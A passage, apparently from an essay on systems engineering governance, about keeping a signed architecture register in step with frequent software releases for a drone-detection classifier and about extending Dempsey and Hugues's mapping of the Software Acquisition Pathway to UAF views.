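| Delegated decision widened | D5 applies to two drones instead of three | The rows for D3 and D5; the base commander's signature |

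Software can detect most of these changes by comparing the system's current settings with the signed register. It could also refuse to load a classifier version that the register doesn't list. Staffing changes are easier to miss because they appear only in the roster, so whoever writes the roster needs an instruction to tell the architect about them.

The current settings should be compared with the last signed version, not with the previous day's settings. An engineer who raised the threshold by 0.01 each month might never make a change that looked worth reporting. After ten months the threshold would be 0.4, and the filter would be dropping more than twice as many drones.

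Frequent software releases make it impractical to review the documents in full each time. If the supplier issues a release every two weeks and a full review takes three days, the architect would spend 78 working days a year on reviews. Checking only the affected rows might take half a day each time, or 13 days a year. The architect could then do one full review a year to look for changes that the smaller checks missed.

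Dempsey and Hugues (2025) address part of this problem in *Synergizing the Software Acquisition Pathway (SWP) with the Unified Architecture Framework (UAF)*. The Software Acquisition Pathway is the Pentagon's process for developing and releasing software quickly. It had 86 programmes when they wrote the paper, and a March 2025 memo made it the preferred route for all software development. They divided the process into 25 scenarios, such as defining what users need, and matched each to some of the 89 views in UAF 1.2.

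Dempsey and Hugues's approach replaces separate documents with one shared model. When a programme refines its list of needs, later scenarios can draw on the same data, and software could generate the required paperwork from it. This reduces the risk that two documents disagree, but somebody still has to update the model when the software changes. They don't list events that should prompt an update, and they leave how to develop and monitor models alongside software to future research.

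The work on people is also limited. In the detailed example, the personnel view lists the people who help define users' needs, but not those who will make decisions once the software is in use.

An architect could fill both gaps with the same method. Each scenario has a trigger, people, inputs, outputs and measures, so "the supplier delivers a new classifier" could be a scenario. The engineer would supply the test results, the architect would revise the affected rows and the base commander would sign them. A useful measure would be the number of days from the software going live to the commander's signature, with a target of zero or less.
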